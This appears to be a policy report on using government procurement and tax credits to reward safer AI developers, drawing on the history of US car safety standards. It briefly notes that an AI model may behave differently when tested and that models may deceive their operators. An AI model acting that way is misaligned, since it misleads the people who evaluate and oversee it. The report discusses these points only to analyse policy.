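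These choices made the mandate much less cost-effective. Fixed restraints prevented about 690 injuries per million dollars spent, compared with 130 for adjustable ones and 200 for the mixture on the road. Based on what whiplash cost victims and insurers, Kahane thought a reasonable return would be between 460 and 1,500 injuries prevented per million dollars. Only fixed restraints reached that range. The industry was therefore partly right to doubt the results of Standard 202, but the problem was the adjustable design that most buyers preferred.

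NHTSA's official test checked the strength of head restraints, and the agency never found a car that failed. The test did not detect that most adjustable restraints sat too low in use to meet the required height. A low restraint could still protect a short person, and a 1978 survey found that 51% of adjustable restraints reached at least the base of the occupant's skull.

NHTSA proposed raising the required height in 1974, partly because people left their restraints down, but never adopted the change. The agency extended the original standard to light trucks in 1991 and later estimated a smaller benefit there, a 6% reduction in injuries. In the Federal Register's *Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standards Head Restraints* (2001), the agency estimated that crashes of all kinds had caused 805,581 whiplash injuries a year between 1988 and 1996, at an annual cost of $5.2 billion. Manufacturers could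 keep using the old standard until September 2009, according to the Code of Federal Regulations (2015), so it lasted for 40 years.

Insurers had meanwhile begun to test and rate seats themselves. Zuby (2008), of the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, told regulators that the insurers' crash test was encouraging effective designs and that the moving test in the new federal standard was unproven. Zuby was promoting the institute's own test, but insurers pay for many of these injuries, so they have a direct financial reason to want a test that predicts them. Drivers' habits changed more slowly than the seats. Insurance-Canada.ca's *Head Restraints* reports that when the institute's researchers observed more than 7,000 vehicles, 60% of head restraints were high enough to protect the driver, but drivers had raised only about one in three of the adjustable ones.

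### Government cars as a first draft of the law

The requirement for head restraints began as a condition for selling cars to the government. In August 1964 Congress barred federal agencies from buying any car without the safety devices that the General Services Administration (GSA), the government's central purchasing office, chose to require. The ban is still in force under the U.S. Code's *Prohibition on acquisition or purchase of motor vehicles by Federal Government* (2002).

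In June 1965 the GSA issued 17 standards for the 1967 models it would buy, according to a 1976 review by GAO, the audit office of Congress. These did not include head restraints, which the GSA proposed in March 1966 with a minimum height of 25 inches. The final version that July raised the minimum to 27.5 inches, the height Standard 202 later used.

On 9 September 1966, President Johnson signed the law that created national car safety standards (Weingroff, 2021, *A Moment in Time*). Congress gave the new safety agency little time to write the standards. The agency proposed one for steering columns that December and issued it two months later. Bunch and Kubacki explain that the agency could work so fast because it had rewritten one of the GSA's purchasing standards. By their account, 16 of the first 22 national standards for passenger cars came wholly or partly from the GSA.

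Head restraints took longer. In December 1966, the agency proposed extending the GSA's requirement to all cars, but it then removed the requirement from the first set of standards to gather more evidence. It reduced the minimum restraint width for bucket seats and added an alternative test in which a sled carries a seat and a dummy. The GSA's work gave the agency a starting point, but the agency still needed more than a year to produce a rule for all cars.

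Most of this equipment was invented outside the GSA. GAO notes that many of the GSA's standards drew on the work of the Society of Automotive Engineers and other technical bodies. University researchers identified the need for steering columns that collapse in a crash, General Motors and other manufacturers spent more than eight years developing them, and the GSA made them a requirement that the safety agency could reuse.

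As a customer, the government had much less influence. A typical order was tiny compared with the national market of about 9 million new cars a year. *Government's Costly Requirements for Its Own Cars Hindering Sales* (Walberg, 1968) reports that the GSA sought 3,177 sedans in early 1968 and received one bid, from American Motors, instead of the usual three or four. The government wanted safer cars, but by law it could pay no more than $1,500 for a sedan, while dealers paid over $1,900 for comparable models. Senator Abraham Ribicoff suspected Ford, General Motors and Chrysler of an unannounced boycott. Walberg, who was hostile to the safety rules, thought the companies could not make a profit at the government's price.

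The limit was clearest in the 1968 model year. For most of it, the government required head restraints in its own cars but not in anyone else's, and 88% of cars still had none.

Government purchasing may have had more effect on steering columns. In 1967, the first model year covered by the GSA's standards, two-thirds of cars had collapsing columns. Manufacturers might have found it cheaper to build one version for every customer than a special one for the government. But General Motors had developed the column before the GSA asked for it, and by then every company could see that Congress was preparing a law. The dates don't show how much each of these factors contributed.

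The early standards seem to have worked as a group. Using accident records from North Carolina and New York, GAO found 15% to 25% fewer deaths and serious injuries in 1966 to 1968 models than in older cars, and 25% to 30% fewer in 1969 and 1970 models. It found little further improvement in 1971 to 1973 models, although the new standards for those years cost about $850 million. Most of the benefit came from requirements based on equipment that companies had already developed, perhaps because the easiest improvements came first.

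Once national standards were in force, the GSA stopped setting more advanced ones for government cars. In *Roles of General Services Administration and Department of Transportation* (1970), the NTSB, the federal board that investigates transport accidents, urged the GSA to set advanced standards again, with grades and labels for safety performance. It also asked the transport department to learn from the results before setting higher standards for everyone.

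### Seat belts: a failed campaign and a free design

Ford tried to sell safety in 1956, when its Lifeguard campaign offered seat belts for an extra $9. The campaign gave the company no clear advantage, and Henry Ford II reportedly complained about Robert McNamara, the senior manager who championed it, saying, "McNamara is selling safety, but Chevrolet is selling cars." Arbel uses the story to illustrate the industry's belief that safety didn't sell, which he says Volvo later proved wrong. Bunch and Kubacki are more cautious, saying it is difficult to tell whether companies that promoted safety gained from it, and that some experts disputed the industry's view that they hadn't. Apart from sales, McNamara also promoted safety because the government might intervene if carmakers did nothing.

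Lap belts became standard equipment largely because of state laws. Illinois was the first state to require them in the front seats of new cars, and about 30 others had followed by the 1966 model year, according to GAO. The consumer advocate Ralph Nader, quoted in *Why Does the Auto Industry Oppose Safety Improvements?*, says the industry accepted belts as standard in January 1964 after pressure from legislators and the public. Nader was the industry's best-known critic, but his account fits the timing of the state laws. The federal government began by setting only quality standards for belts, which the Federal Register (1964) describes as essentially those of the Society of Automotive Engineers.

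Volvo is the best evidence for the market account. It made three-point belts standard nine years before US law required any belts in new cars, and customers rewarded it. But three-point belts took decades to become the norm elsewhere, even though rivals could copy the design for free. They may have been slow to do so because a reputation for being the safest is worth most to the company that already has it. Volvo's success shows that one company can profit from a reputation for safety, but not that others will follow. It also doesn't show that a government reward is necessary, since Volvo acted without one.

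Kahane (2015), in *Lives Saved by Vehicle Safety Technologies*, estimates that vehicle improvements saved 613,501 lives in the United States between 1960 and 2012, including lives saved by equipment that manufacturers fitted before any standard required it. The risk of death fell gradually over the period, except for a sharp drop between 1984 and 1988, when states began to require people to wear seat belts and millions started using belts that had been in their cars for years.

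### Airbags: an order for 5,000 Fords

Regulators moved well ahead of the market on airbags. In November 1970 the National Highway Safety Bureau (1970), NHTSA's predecessor, announced that every car built after July 1973 would need front-seat protection that worked without any action by the occupant, such as airbags or self-fastening belts. That deadline passed without a lasting requirement, as did a later one of September 1983. GAO's *Passive Restraints for Automobile Occupants* (1979), published while the later deadline was pending, warned that an inflating airbag might injure someone sitting out of position and called for evidence from actual use.

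The government then gathered some of the evidence by buying cars with airbags. The GSA and NHTSA ordered 5,000 Ford Tempos from the 1985 model year with airbags for the driver. Ford was the only bidder. GAO's *Status of Two Department of Transportation Air Bag Projects* (1984) concluded that NHTSA could lawfully run the project as research and could encourage other fleet owners to order such cars. Driver's *Saving Face* (1986) reported that Ford began to offer the airbags to the public in 1986 as an option on the Tempo and a sister model. The Los Angeles Times' *Government to Buy Cars Equipped With Air Bags* reported that the government bought 1,500 more cars with airbags in 1987 for $12 million, or $8,000 each.

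*Crash Experience of Government Sponsored Air Bag Vehicles Through March 31, 1989* (Roberts, 1989) reported the results for these cars and 539 police cars that NHTSA had fitted with airbags. The airbags inflated in 167 crashes, in which 14 people had moderate or serious injuries and nobody had a worse injury. Two more airbags inflated in empty parked cars, which led to design changes. One driver died in a collision with a heavy truck, which destroyed the car's electrical system before the airbag could inflate. Investigators judged that no airbag would have saved the driver.

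In 1988 Chrysler made driver airbags standard on six car lines, according to Automotive Fleet's *Chrysler Introduces Driver-Side Air Bags* (1988). Automotive Fleet's *An Estimated 15,000 Saved by Airbags in Last 20 Years* (2004) reports that in July 1984 the Transportation Secretary, Elizabeth Dole, had ordered carmakers to install driver airbags or automatic belts by 1989. This mandate gave every company a reason to install one or the other, but it doesn't by itself explain why companies chose airbags. The government's purchase of cars with airbags may also have made that choice easier by showing that airbags worked in ordinary driving and by giving Ford a reason to start production.

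### How far the comparison carries over to AI

Car buyers had a stronger reason to pay for head restraints than AI customers have to pay for protection against misuse, because a restraint protected the buyer's own neck. Yet 97% of 1967 cars lacked one. This weakens the hope that demand alone will lead AI developers to protect against misuse. However, AI's business customers are better informed than a family choosing a car in 1967, and some test products before buying. The history of cars is therefore weaker evidence about whether demand will produce the reliability that these customers want for themselves.

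A head restraint is also far easier to specify than a safe AI model. An inspector could measure 27.5 inches with a ruler and apply a load of 200 pounds to the seat, and researchers could then check the requirement against thousands of crashes. Even so, the official test missed that most people never raised the pad. AI has no agreed measurement of this kind for its most serious risks, and an AI model, unlike a car seat, may behave differently when it is being tested. Adjustable restraints are still a relevant example, because customers can also change how an AI model works after it has passed a test, for instance by connecting it to new tools.

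AI changes faster than cars do, so a standard would probably go out of date sooner, but safety improvements could also reach users sooner. The original head restraint standard could last 40 years because seats changed slowly. A standard for AI that named particular techniques could be out of date within months. Improvements to cars also reached the public slowly. In 1979, ten years after the mandate, 14% of cars on American roads still had no head restraints, because people kept their old cars. A developer that serves its model over the internet can correct a fault for all its customers at once. Carmakers' main complaint about the first standards was that they needed more time to redesign their products, and that objection is weaker for a change in software.

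The car and AI industries are most alike in their number of producers. Three large companies dominated American car production in the 1960s, and only a few companies train the most capable AI models. In either industry, a government that sets a demanding condition may attract few bidders. The US government had one bidder for its sedans in 1968 and one for its airbag cars in the 1980s. One supplier was enough for the airbag trial, which was meant to gather evidence, but would not be enough for a policy meant to change the whole industry. Foreign producers are also harder to reach in AI. Standard 202 applied to every passenger car sold in the United States, wherever it was built, whereas people can download some AI models from abroad without buying anything.

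The greatest difference between cars and AI is how many people a single failure can harm. Kahane estimated that without head restraints, rear-end crashes in 1979 would have hurt about 500,000 people in front seats and killed about 700, though 44% of the injured would have needed no treatment. Each crash harmed a few people and added to the evidence, so regulators could correct their mistakes. A fault in a widely used AI model can affect all its users at once, and regulators can't let many catastrophes happen in order to learn from them.

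That also limits what governments can learn from a trial purchase. A common rule of thumb is that if a harmful event has not occurred in a given number of trials, its true rate is probably below three divided by that number. For 167 airbag deployments without a severe injury, that upper limit is about 2%. This was useful evidence about a device meant to prevent frequent injuries. But a 2% chance of catastrophe each time someone used an AI model in a certain way would be intolerable, and ruling out much smaller chances would take an enormous trial. Government purchases could therefore produce good evidence about everyday reliability and common security failures, but little about the rarest and worst outcomes.

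Government purchasing helped prepare for safety regulation, but the evidence does not support the claim that buyers wanted head restraints and the law merely followed. The GSA wrote requirements for cars the government was going to buy anyway, so its texts were ready when Congress demanded national standards in a hurry. The airbag order supplied a record of real crashes while companies were deciding how to meet a deadline. An agency buying AI could do similar work by putting a safety requirement into its own contracts, finding out where the wording fails, and publishing the results. These would be most useful if a law followed. Without the 1966 act, the 27.5-inch rule would have applied only to cars the government bought.

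## How can a government favour safer AI developers when it buys?

Suppose a tax agency wants an AI assistant to draft replies to taxpayers' letters. Officials write a specification, decide which companies may bid, score the bids, sign a contract, check how the assistant performs and decide whether to renew the contract. They can consider safety at every stage, but they can reward a developer for doing more than the minimum only at some of them.

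### From specification to renewal

The specification describes what the agency is buying. The tax agency could require an assistant that never reveals one taxpayer's records to another and that ignores instructions hidden in a letter. It could also name the test that bidders must pass, so that it doesn't rely on their descriptions. These requirements make the product safer, but a bidder that exceeds them gains nothing.

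Officials can use an eligibility condition to exclude suppliers that fall short on safety, an evaluation preference to favour safer bids, or both. Tillipman (2026), in *‘Voluntary’ Until the Government Is Your Customer*, argues that a preference is often more powerful at first, because companies change their behaviour to win points before anyone announces a requirement.

Preferences and voluntary schemes also tend to become requirements. FedRAMP, the US programme for approving the security of cloud services, began as guidance, became a practical necessity for selling to agencies and later became law. Contractors can slow this process, and Tillipman notes that they narrowed the Pentagon's cybersecurity standard and delayed it for years. Still, a developer that expects a preference to become a requirement has a reason to invest in safety even when the points are worth little.

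The developer can change its model after the sale, so the agency needs contract terms that require notice of changes and allow the agency to test the new version and stop using it if the results are bad. Zava (2026) argues in *AI Contracts Need a Model Evaluation Window* that buyers need access to a model's successor to run their own tests, as well as advance notice of the model's withdrawal. These rights only help if the agency has the staff to exercise them.

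When a contract comes up for renewal, the agency can compare the developer's promises with its record. A developer that expects this has a reason to maintain its safeguards after winning the contract. But moving to another supplier is expensive, and the developer knows it, so a threat not to renew may be weak.

Few existing contracts make much use of these opportunities. The Federation of American Scientists' *How State Should Purchase AI to Ensure Accountable Use* (2026) analysed thousands of state AI contracts in California, Florida and Utah. It found that 77% of their provisions were boilerplate, 3.0% dealt with cybersecurity, and 2.4% dealt with fairness and accountability. Some contracts run for a decade or more. Governments also acquire AI when they renew a broader technology contract to which the supplier has added AI features, and there may then be no new competition in which to award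 safety points. The federation proposes requiring suppliers to provide a fact sheet about their AI to win or renew a contract.

### A scoring example

Two companies bid for the tax agency's contract. The agency gives capability 50% of the score, price 30% and safety 20%.

| | Weight | Bidder A | Bidder B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capability | 50% | 90 | 84 |
| Price | 30% | 80 | 72 |
| Safety | 20% | 50 | 85 |
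| Weighted total | | 79.0 | 80.6 |

B wins by 1.6 points, although A is cheaper and more capable. A common formula for the price score is 100 times the lowest bid divided by the bidder's own price. If the lowest bid was $8 million, from a third, much weaker company, then A's price score of 80 means it bid $10 million, and B's score of 72 means it bid about $11.1 million. The agency would therefore pay about $1.1 million more for an assistant that is safer but slightly less capable.

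The result depends on how accurate the safety score is. If B deserved a safety score of 75 instead of 85, its total would be 78.6 and A should have won. An error of 8 points would produce a tie.

The winner also depends on how much weight safety gets. If safety counted for 10%, and capability and price shared the rest in the same proportion as before, A would win by 82.6 to 80.1. B wins only if safety counts for more than about 16%. An agency could therefore announce a safety preference and apply it honestly without ever changing who wins a contract.

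The weights also affect how a losing bidder responds. To beat B next time, A could raise its safety score by just over 8 points, raise its capability score by just over 3, or cut its price by about $625,000. A preference encourages safety work only when that work is a cheap enough way to gain points. If it would cost A more than the price cut, A does better to cut its price, unless the same work would help it win other customers.

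The agency could instead set a minimum safety standard. If it required a safety score of 60 and then compared only capability and price, it would exclude A and choose B. B would still qualify if its score were overstated by 10 points, so the award would be less sensitive to an error in B's score. But B would have no reason to aim for 85 when 60 was enough. If the minimum were 50, both would qualify and A would win. An agency can combine the two methods by excluding seriously unsafe products and giving points for safety above the minimum.

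Many US agencies rate bids as "acceptable" or "outstanding", for example, and justify the rating in writing instead of adding up numerical scores. They face the same trade-offs, though these may be harder for outsiders to see.

### What US agencies require

A new General Services Administration (GSA) clause for AI contracts took effect on 19 October 2026. The GSA issued it as a deviation, an authorised departure from its rules that it can use before completing formal rulemaking. The clause is mainly about protecting government data, but parts of it deal with safety.

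*GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts* (Will, 2026) reports that a contractor must tell the government within seven calendar days of any change that materially weakens the model's safeguards, increases bias or makes answers less truthful. The government may run automated tests for safety and other qualities, and it may suspend use of the model at any time. An earlier draft allowed suspension only until the contractor fixed the problem.

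The clause generally takes precedence over a supplier's conflicting policies and terms of service, according to *GSA Releases Final Language of AI Contract Clause*, a summary by the law firm Wiley. Otherwise, a developer could promise in the contract to give notice of model changes but reserve the right in its standard terms to make them without notice. But developers also use their terms to forbid dangerous uses, so putting the government's terms first increases safety only if they are at least as protective as the developer's. During the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic, the GSA proposed requiring that models be available for any lawful purpose. Americans for Responsible Innovation opposed this condition in *ARI Warns GSA Any Lawful Use AI Procurement Stipulation Poses Grave Risks*.

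The clause sets minimum duties, so a developer earns nothing extra for strengthening its safeguards. The notice provision doesn't forbid weakening them, and an agency could use a weakened model for up to a week before hearing of the change. The contractor also makes the first judgment about whether a change is "material". Critics have focused on other vague terms. In *‘Hallelujah’: Stakeholders react with praise and concern to GSA AI acquisitions clause* (Will, 2026), Corynne McSherry of the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, objects that the government may also test for "unsolicited ideological content", which the clause doesn't define. Quinn Anex-Ries of the Center for Democracy & Technology calls the final version a significant improvement on the drafts.

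In a May 2026 letter, Americans for Responsible Innovation proposed going much further. A developer would need clearance from a government evaluation before it could win federal contracts. The review would cover developers that spent at least $100 million on computing for frontier training in the past year, or that earn at least $500 million a year from AI. Evaluators would first examine hacking abilities and chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear and explosive threats. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the Commerce Department office that tests frontier models, would at least advise on the methods.

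This condition would cover risks to the public that the GSA clause barely addresses, but it is also pass or fail, so a developer that barely passed would have the same right to sell as one that passed easily. The letter also asks for a public catalogue of methods and findings so that people can compare developers. If the findings were detailed enough, agencies could use them to award points.

A government can make an evaluation a condition of purchase only once that evaluation exists. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) makes this point about a similar federal blueprint, whose "procurement gate" depends on steps it does not spell out. President Trump's June 2026 executive order created only a voluntary evaluation. Agencies could give bidders credit for taking part, and Tillipman expects participation to influence purchasing decisions even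 when agencies don't ask for it, because purchasing staff cannot test a frontier model themselves.

Such credit would be a poor measure of safety. Under the order, officials decide whether a model has crossed a classified capability threshold, which makes it a "covered frontier model". Tillipman calls this designation a risk label and warns against mistaking it for a seal of approval. An agency that gave points for taking part would reward openness to testing, which is useful, but a developer could earn those points with a dangerous model.

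### What California has done since March 2026

The Governor of California's *Executive Order N-5-26* (2026), signed on 30 March, gave two state departments 120 days to recommend new certifications for companies that want to sell to the state. Suppliers would attest to and explain their safeguards against illegal content, harmful bias and violations of civil rights. The order also refers generally to public safety and misuse, but does not mention biological weapons, hacking or loss of control.

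The order was a first step towards a minimum standard. It did not create the certifications or direct agencies to re-evaluate existing contracts. The law firm Ropes & Gray points out that the approach relies on suppliers' own statements, though a company that misrepresented its safeguards could face penalties for fraud or false claims. That threat is strongest when a statement is specific, because it would be easier to prove that a company never ran a named test than that its policies were not "responsible".

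The recommendations were due on 28 July 2026. NationGraph's *California's AI procurement clock ran out and the RFPs started pouring in* refers to certification standards that suppliers must now meet, but it does not quote or name any. The Governor of California's *Executive Order N-9-26* (2026), signed in September, refers to the March order but does not mention a certification produced under it. There is therefore little public evidence that California already admits or excludes AI suppliers based on certification.

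NationGraph, which tracks public purchasing, also counted nine AI tenders in California in the 30 days to 27 August, compared with a monthly average of 2.8, and attributed the rise to the deadline. The timing fits, but the order covers state contracting, and the buyers NationGraph names include a city housing authority and the San Diego police. A larger peak of 17 tenders came in July 2025, before the order existed.

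In the meantime, California agreed a deal in June that gives state agencies Claude at half price, with training and technical support, according to Maxwell (2026), in *California Partners With Anthropic to Bring Claude AI Tools to State*. Older rules still apply. Suppliers must disclose generative AI on a state form when they bid, and the California Department of Technology's *Technology Letter 25-01* requires agencies to run trial projects in a protected test environment. These rules help the state know what it is buying, but they give safer bidders no advantage.

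The state's more ambitious plans now go beyond purchasing. The September order set a deadline of 1 May 2027 for criteria that independent verifiers must meet. In November, state officials recommended mandatory safety standards and outside testing for AI companies (Governor of California, *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger*, 2026). Those rules would apply to developers whether or not they sell to the state.

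### Practice in the EU and UK

A network of public buyers supported by the European Commission publishes model contract clauses for AI, which it updated in March 2025. One version follows the requirements for high-risk systems in the EU's AI Act, including risk management, record-keeping and human oversight. A lighter version covers other systems. The clauses are optional for buyers, and they impose duties on the supplier that wins the contract without affecting which supplier is chosen.

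The AI Act also requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce serious risks, whoever their customers are. A European agency that gave bidders points for obeying the Act would be rewarding them for what they must already do, so a useful preference would have to reward safety work beyond the Act's requirements.

The UK government's guidelines for buying AI, first published in 2020, advise departments to assess a system's risks before purchase and to plan for its whole life. They include no standard bonus for safer developers. UK central government has applied a true preference in another field, where it has required departments to give at least 10% of the score in major contracts to "social value", which covers aims such as creating jobs and cutting emissions. In the scoring example, a weight of 10% for safety would have left the contract with A.

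The table separates rules that reward extra safety from those that only set a minimum.

| Rule or proposal | Status | What it involves | Does it reward extra safety? |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSA clause | In effect since October 2026 | Notice of weakened safeguards, government testing and the right to suspend use | No |
| California's order N-5-26 | Recommendations were due in July 2026 | Suppliers' statements about their own safeguards | No |
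| Americans for Responsible Innovation's proposal | Proposed in May 2026 | Clearance from a government evaluation before federal sales | No |
| EU model clauses | Voluntary | Safety duties for the winning supplier | No |
| EU and UK rules on scoring bids | In force | Permission to give points for qualities related to the purchase | Only if the buyer chooses to |

### What the law lets a buyer reward

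The EU's 2014 procurement directive requires every criterion for choosing the winner to relate to the subject matter of the contract, meaning what the agency is buying. The UK's Procurement Act 2023 has a similar rule and also requires criteria to be clear, measurable, specific and proportionate.

This rule lets a buyer consider benefits to other people as well as to itself. In 2002 the EU's Court of Justice accepted that Helsinki could give bus companies extra points for quieter and less polluting vehicles, although the benefits went to people across the city. By the same reasoning, a tax agency could probably give points to an assistant that refuses to help strangers write malicious software, because that refusal is a quality of the model the agency is buying.

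The court set a limit in 2003, in a case about an Austrian electricity contract. The buyer had given 45% of the score to renewable energy, and the court accepted that weight. But the points depended on how much renewable electricity each bidder could supply beyond what the buyer expected to use. The court ruled that this had no link to the contract, since it rewarded sales to other customers. It also objected that the buyer had no effective way to check bidders' claims.

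European law gives agencies room to reward safer AI products and some safer practices, but little room to reward a developer's overall commitment to safety. An agency could give points for the strength of a model's safeguards. It could probably also give points for how the developer tested that model, because the EU procurement directive allows criteria about how a supplier produces what it sells. It would struggle to justify points for the developer's total safety budget or for research on models the agency will never use. The directive's preamble also says that buyers may not require bidders to have a general policy of corporate responsibility.

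US federal law makes competition the default, so an agency may include restrictive conditions only as far as its needs require or another law authorises. The Pentagon could easily explain why it needs a secure model, but a tax agency would find it harder to explain why a company that drafts its letters must obtain clearance for an unrelated model it plans to release to the public. The proposal by Americans for Responsible Innovation would have a stronger legal basis if Congress enacted it, as the group's letter recommends.

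Presidents can set some conditions for contractors by executive order, but courts have limited this power. Several federal appeals courts upheld orders blocking President Biden's requirement that contractors' employees be vaccinated against COVID-19, because they doubted that the purchasing statute authorised it. Courts could raise the same objection to a broad AI safety condition that is only loosely connected to the government's own purchases.

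Losing bidders can also challenge an award. In the United States, they can argue before the Government Accountability Office (GAO) or a court that officials ignored the published criteria or scored the bids unreasonably. An award decided by 1.6 points on a disputed safety test would be an obvious one to challenge. The risk of a challenge gives officials a reason to prefer simple requirements they can document, even when a more ambitious preference would do more for safety.

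### How much a public contract is worth to a developer

Public contracts are small compared with what the largest developers earn. In July 2025 the Pentagon gave Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI contracts, each worth up to $200 million over its life. That maximum is 1.2% of Anthropic's revenue in the third quarter of 2026 alone, which was $17 billion according to its securities filing. State purchases are usually much smaller, with a median value of about $1 million across more than 600 AI contracts, according to the Federation of American Scientists.

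A preference is worth less than the whole contract because it only improves a bidder's chance of winning. Suppose a developer would make a 30% profit on a $200 million contract, and better safety would raise its chance of winning by 25 percentage points. The expected gain is $15 million, which could pay for extra testing or more security staff. A developer would not delay a major launch for that amount if the delay cost even 1% of a quarter's revenue. For Anthropic, that 1% would be $170 million.

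Developers may want public customers more than the revenue suggests. In August 2025 OpenAI and Anthropic each offered their assistants to federal agencies for $1, presumably because they expected larger sales later or valued the government's endorsement. California's half-price deal suggests a similar motive. A developer that will accept almost no money to gain access might also accept safety conditions. But an agency that pays $1 cannot offer much of a price advantage, so its influence comes from the threat of excluding a developer.

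An agency's influence over developers depends on what alternatives it has. If only three developers can do the work and two refuse a safety condition, the agency has to accept the third's price, weaken the condition or go without. An agency that needs the most capable model available has less influence than one whose task many models can do.

### How requirements reach other suppliers

Governments buy much of their AI indirectly, inside products from consultants, cloud companies and software firms. A requirement on those contractors can reach the developer whose model they use, even if the developer has never signed a government contract. Some clauses require contractors to impose the same terms on their subcontractors. Tillipman cites a Department of Energy clause on ideological bias that applies to subcontractors at every level. Even without such a clause, a contractor may demand written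 assurances from its suppliers, because it can face penalties under the False Claims Act if a supplier's failure makes the contractor's statements to the government untrue.

One of the main disputes over the GSA clause was which companies in the supply chain it should cover. The June draft covered developers, operators, integrators and service providers throughout the chain (Letson, Fuentes and Delmare, 2026, *GSA Proposes Sweeping AI Data Safeguarding Rules for LLM Contractors*). PSC (2026), a trade association for government contractors, called the draft's requirements unworkable for developers of open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. If a consulting firm runs such a model on its own servers, the developer may not know that the government is a customer and cannot control how the firm uses the model.

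The final clause applies to subcontractors only if they handle government data. This limit makes sense for protecting data, but less so for controlling misuse or a model's own harmful behaviour. Those risks depend heavily on how the developer trained the model, even if the developer never sees the agency's data.

Indirect sales could still increase the government's influence considerably. Suppose a developer earns 2% of its revenue from public bodies and another 15% from companies that use its model in work for the government. If its revenue equalled Anthropic's in the third quarter, the direct sales would be worth $340 million and the two together $2.9 billion. If contractors could not use a model that failed a safety requirement, the developer could lose up to $2.9 billion in sales, rather than only its own public contracts. The loss could be smaller, because contractors could use one model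 for government work and another for everyone else.

Requirements can spread further still, to products sold outside government. Section 508, the federal accessibility law, requires agencies to buy technology that people with disabilities can use. According to Tillipman, suppliers found it cheaper to build accessibility into their ordinary products than to maintain separate federal and commercial versions, and other large customers began to ask for the same accessibility documents. AI developers might do the same with better security or testing, which can benefit every customer at little extra cost. They have less reason to extend a safeguard that makes the model slower or leads it to refuse more requests, since they could limit it to a separate government version.

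Minimum duties are easier to pass down a supply chain than preferences, because a contractor can copy a duty to report weakened safeguards into its agreement with the developer, but not the points an agency awards for safety. Still, if those points help it win the contract, the contractor has a reason to choose a safer model and perhaps to pay more for it. This only works if the agency scores the safety of the model inside the product as well as the contractor's own procedures.

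## How would subsidies for AI safety work, and would they buy additional safety?

Points for safety in a tender matter only to developers whose models are used in government work. A safety subsidy can also fund research that no agency would buy, such as a study of why models deceive their operators. The two most developed US proposals would provide the subsidy through the tax code.

### Two proposals for tax credits

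In March 2025 Americans for Responsible Innovation began asking Republicans in Congress to add a credit for AI safety research to that year's budget package. Axios expected lawmakers to accept a financial incentive more readily than new rules, in which Republicans had almost no interest. Congress passed the package that July without the credit.

Under the proposal, a developer could claim a tax credit worth 25% of its spending on qualifying safety research. Americans for Responsible Innovation attached three conditions. The developer would have to spend more than it did the year before, publish its findings (with redactions where publication would be dangerous), and maintain a public responsible scaling policy, which explains how it assesses its models' dangers and what it will do about them. The Treasury and the Internal Revenue Service (IRS), the federal tax authority, would run the credit,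 which would expire after ten years unless Congress renewed it.

The scaling-policy condition would change little at the largest developers because, as Haykel notes, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google already publish scaling policies. The publication condition would do more, because outsiders could judge whether the money produced real research and rivals could use the results. But a developer that publishes a technique gives up the advantage of keeping it secret, so it has a reason to claim the subsidy for its least valuable findings. To reduce this problem, Arbel proposes patents that rivals could license at modest royalties.

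Eyal-Cohen and Arbel start from the claim that AI developers spend tens to hundreds of times as much on capability as on safety. They propose a research credit, a credit for customers who buy secure AI products, and recapture, which would require a developer that proves unsafe to repay its tax benefits, with the money going to public safety research. *Tax Levers for a Safer AI Future*, an earlier version by Eyal and Arbel, also included escalating tax penalties. Narotzki, a tax scholar who reviewed that draft, describes surcharges for preventable risks, such as deploying a system that foreseeably damages critical infrastructure.

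The customer credit could easily be the most expensive part. If a developer sold $10 billion of certified services a year to customers who owe US tax, Arbel's illustrative 10% rate would cost the treasury $1 billion a year. Much of that would go to customers who would have bought the service anyway. But the credit would give the developer a strong reason to get certified, because an uncertified rival would have to charge about 10% less to match its price after the credit. How much the credit improved safety would depend on what the certificate required.

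Recapture would cost little, but it would be a weak deterrent to catastrophe. A developer with a 1% chance of having to repay $35 million in credits has an expected loss of $350,000, and it would never have to repay more than it received, however much harm it caused. It would also have a reason to play down incidents that might trigger repayment. Recapture can also be defended on grounds of fairness. Harpaz (2026), reviewing a related paper by Eyal, explains that a government that subsidises a risky project also subsidises the harm the project does to others, which makes the public an involuntary insurer.

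### What a 25% credit would pay for

If a developer raised its safety spending from $100 million to $140 million, a 25% credit on the increase would pay $10 million, and a 25% credit on all $140 million would pay $35 million.

The $10 million figure fits the proposal's purpose, but the $35 million figure fits its text better. Haykel says the baseline is meant to reward new investment rather than existing investment. Yet the memo requires higher spending to qualify for the credit but does not require the developer to subtract last year's spending from the claim. In Haykel's example, a company with $40 million of qualifying research gets a credit on all of it. Haykel also confuses a credit with an exemption by treating the resulting $10 million as tax-free income. At the 21% corporate rate, that exemption would save the company $2.1 million, while a $10 million credit would save it $10 million.

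If only $10 million of the increase were new research and the other $30 million were relabelled product testing, the treasury would pay the same amount for a quarter of the research.

| | Credit on the increase | Credit on all safety spending |
|---|---|---|
| Treasury pays | $10 million | $35 million |
| Cost per dollar of new research, if all $40 million is new | $0.25 | $0.88 |
| Cost per dollar of new research, if $30 million is relabelled | $1.00 | $3.50 |

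These figures apply only if the credit caused the new research. If the developer had planned to spend $140 million anyway, the treasury would get no additional research for its money in either column.

A credit on the whole amount would also penalise large increases. Over three years, a developer that raised its spending by $1 million a year, to $101 million, $102 million and $103 million, would collect about $76.5 million for doing $6 million more research than if it had stayed at $100 million. A developer that went straight to $140 million and stayed there would do $120 million more research but collect only $35 million, because it would meet the condition only in the first year.

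### Why last year's spending is a poor baseline

A credit on the increase avoids that result, but it gives the developer very little reason to spend more. An extra dollar of research this year earns 25 cents. It also raises next year's baseline by a dollar, which reduces next year's credit by 25 cents. If the developer discounts future money at 10% a year, the extra dollar is worth

0.25 − 0.25/1.10 = 0.023

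or about 2.3 cents. A developer could earn more by alternating. If it spent $140 million one year and $100 million the next, it would collect $10 million every second year, while a developer that stayed at $140 million would collect $10 million once.

Congress has made a similar mistake before. The general US research credit began in 1981, also at 25%, and its baseline was a company's average research spending over the previous three years, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The Federal Research and Development (R&D) Tax Credit* (2026). By the same calculation, and ignoring the credit's other limits, an extra dollar of research gained a company about 4.3 cents. GAO's *Tax Policy and Administration* (1989) concluded that a fixed baseline that grew with the economy would give companies a stronger incentive. Congress dropped the moving average that year and tied the baseline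 to each company's past ratio of research to sales. A baseline of one year's spending would give companies a weaker incentive than the three-year average Congress abandoned.

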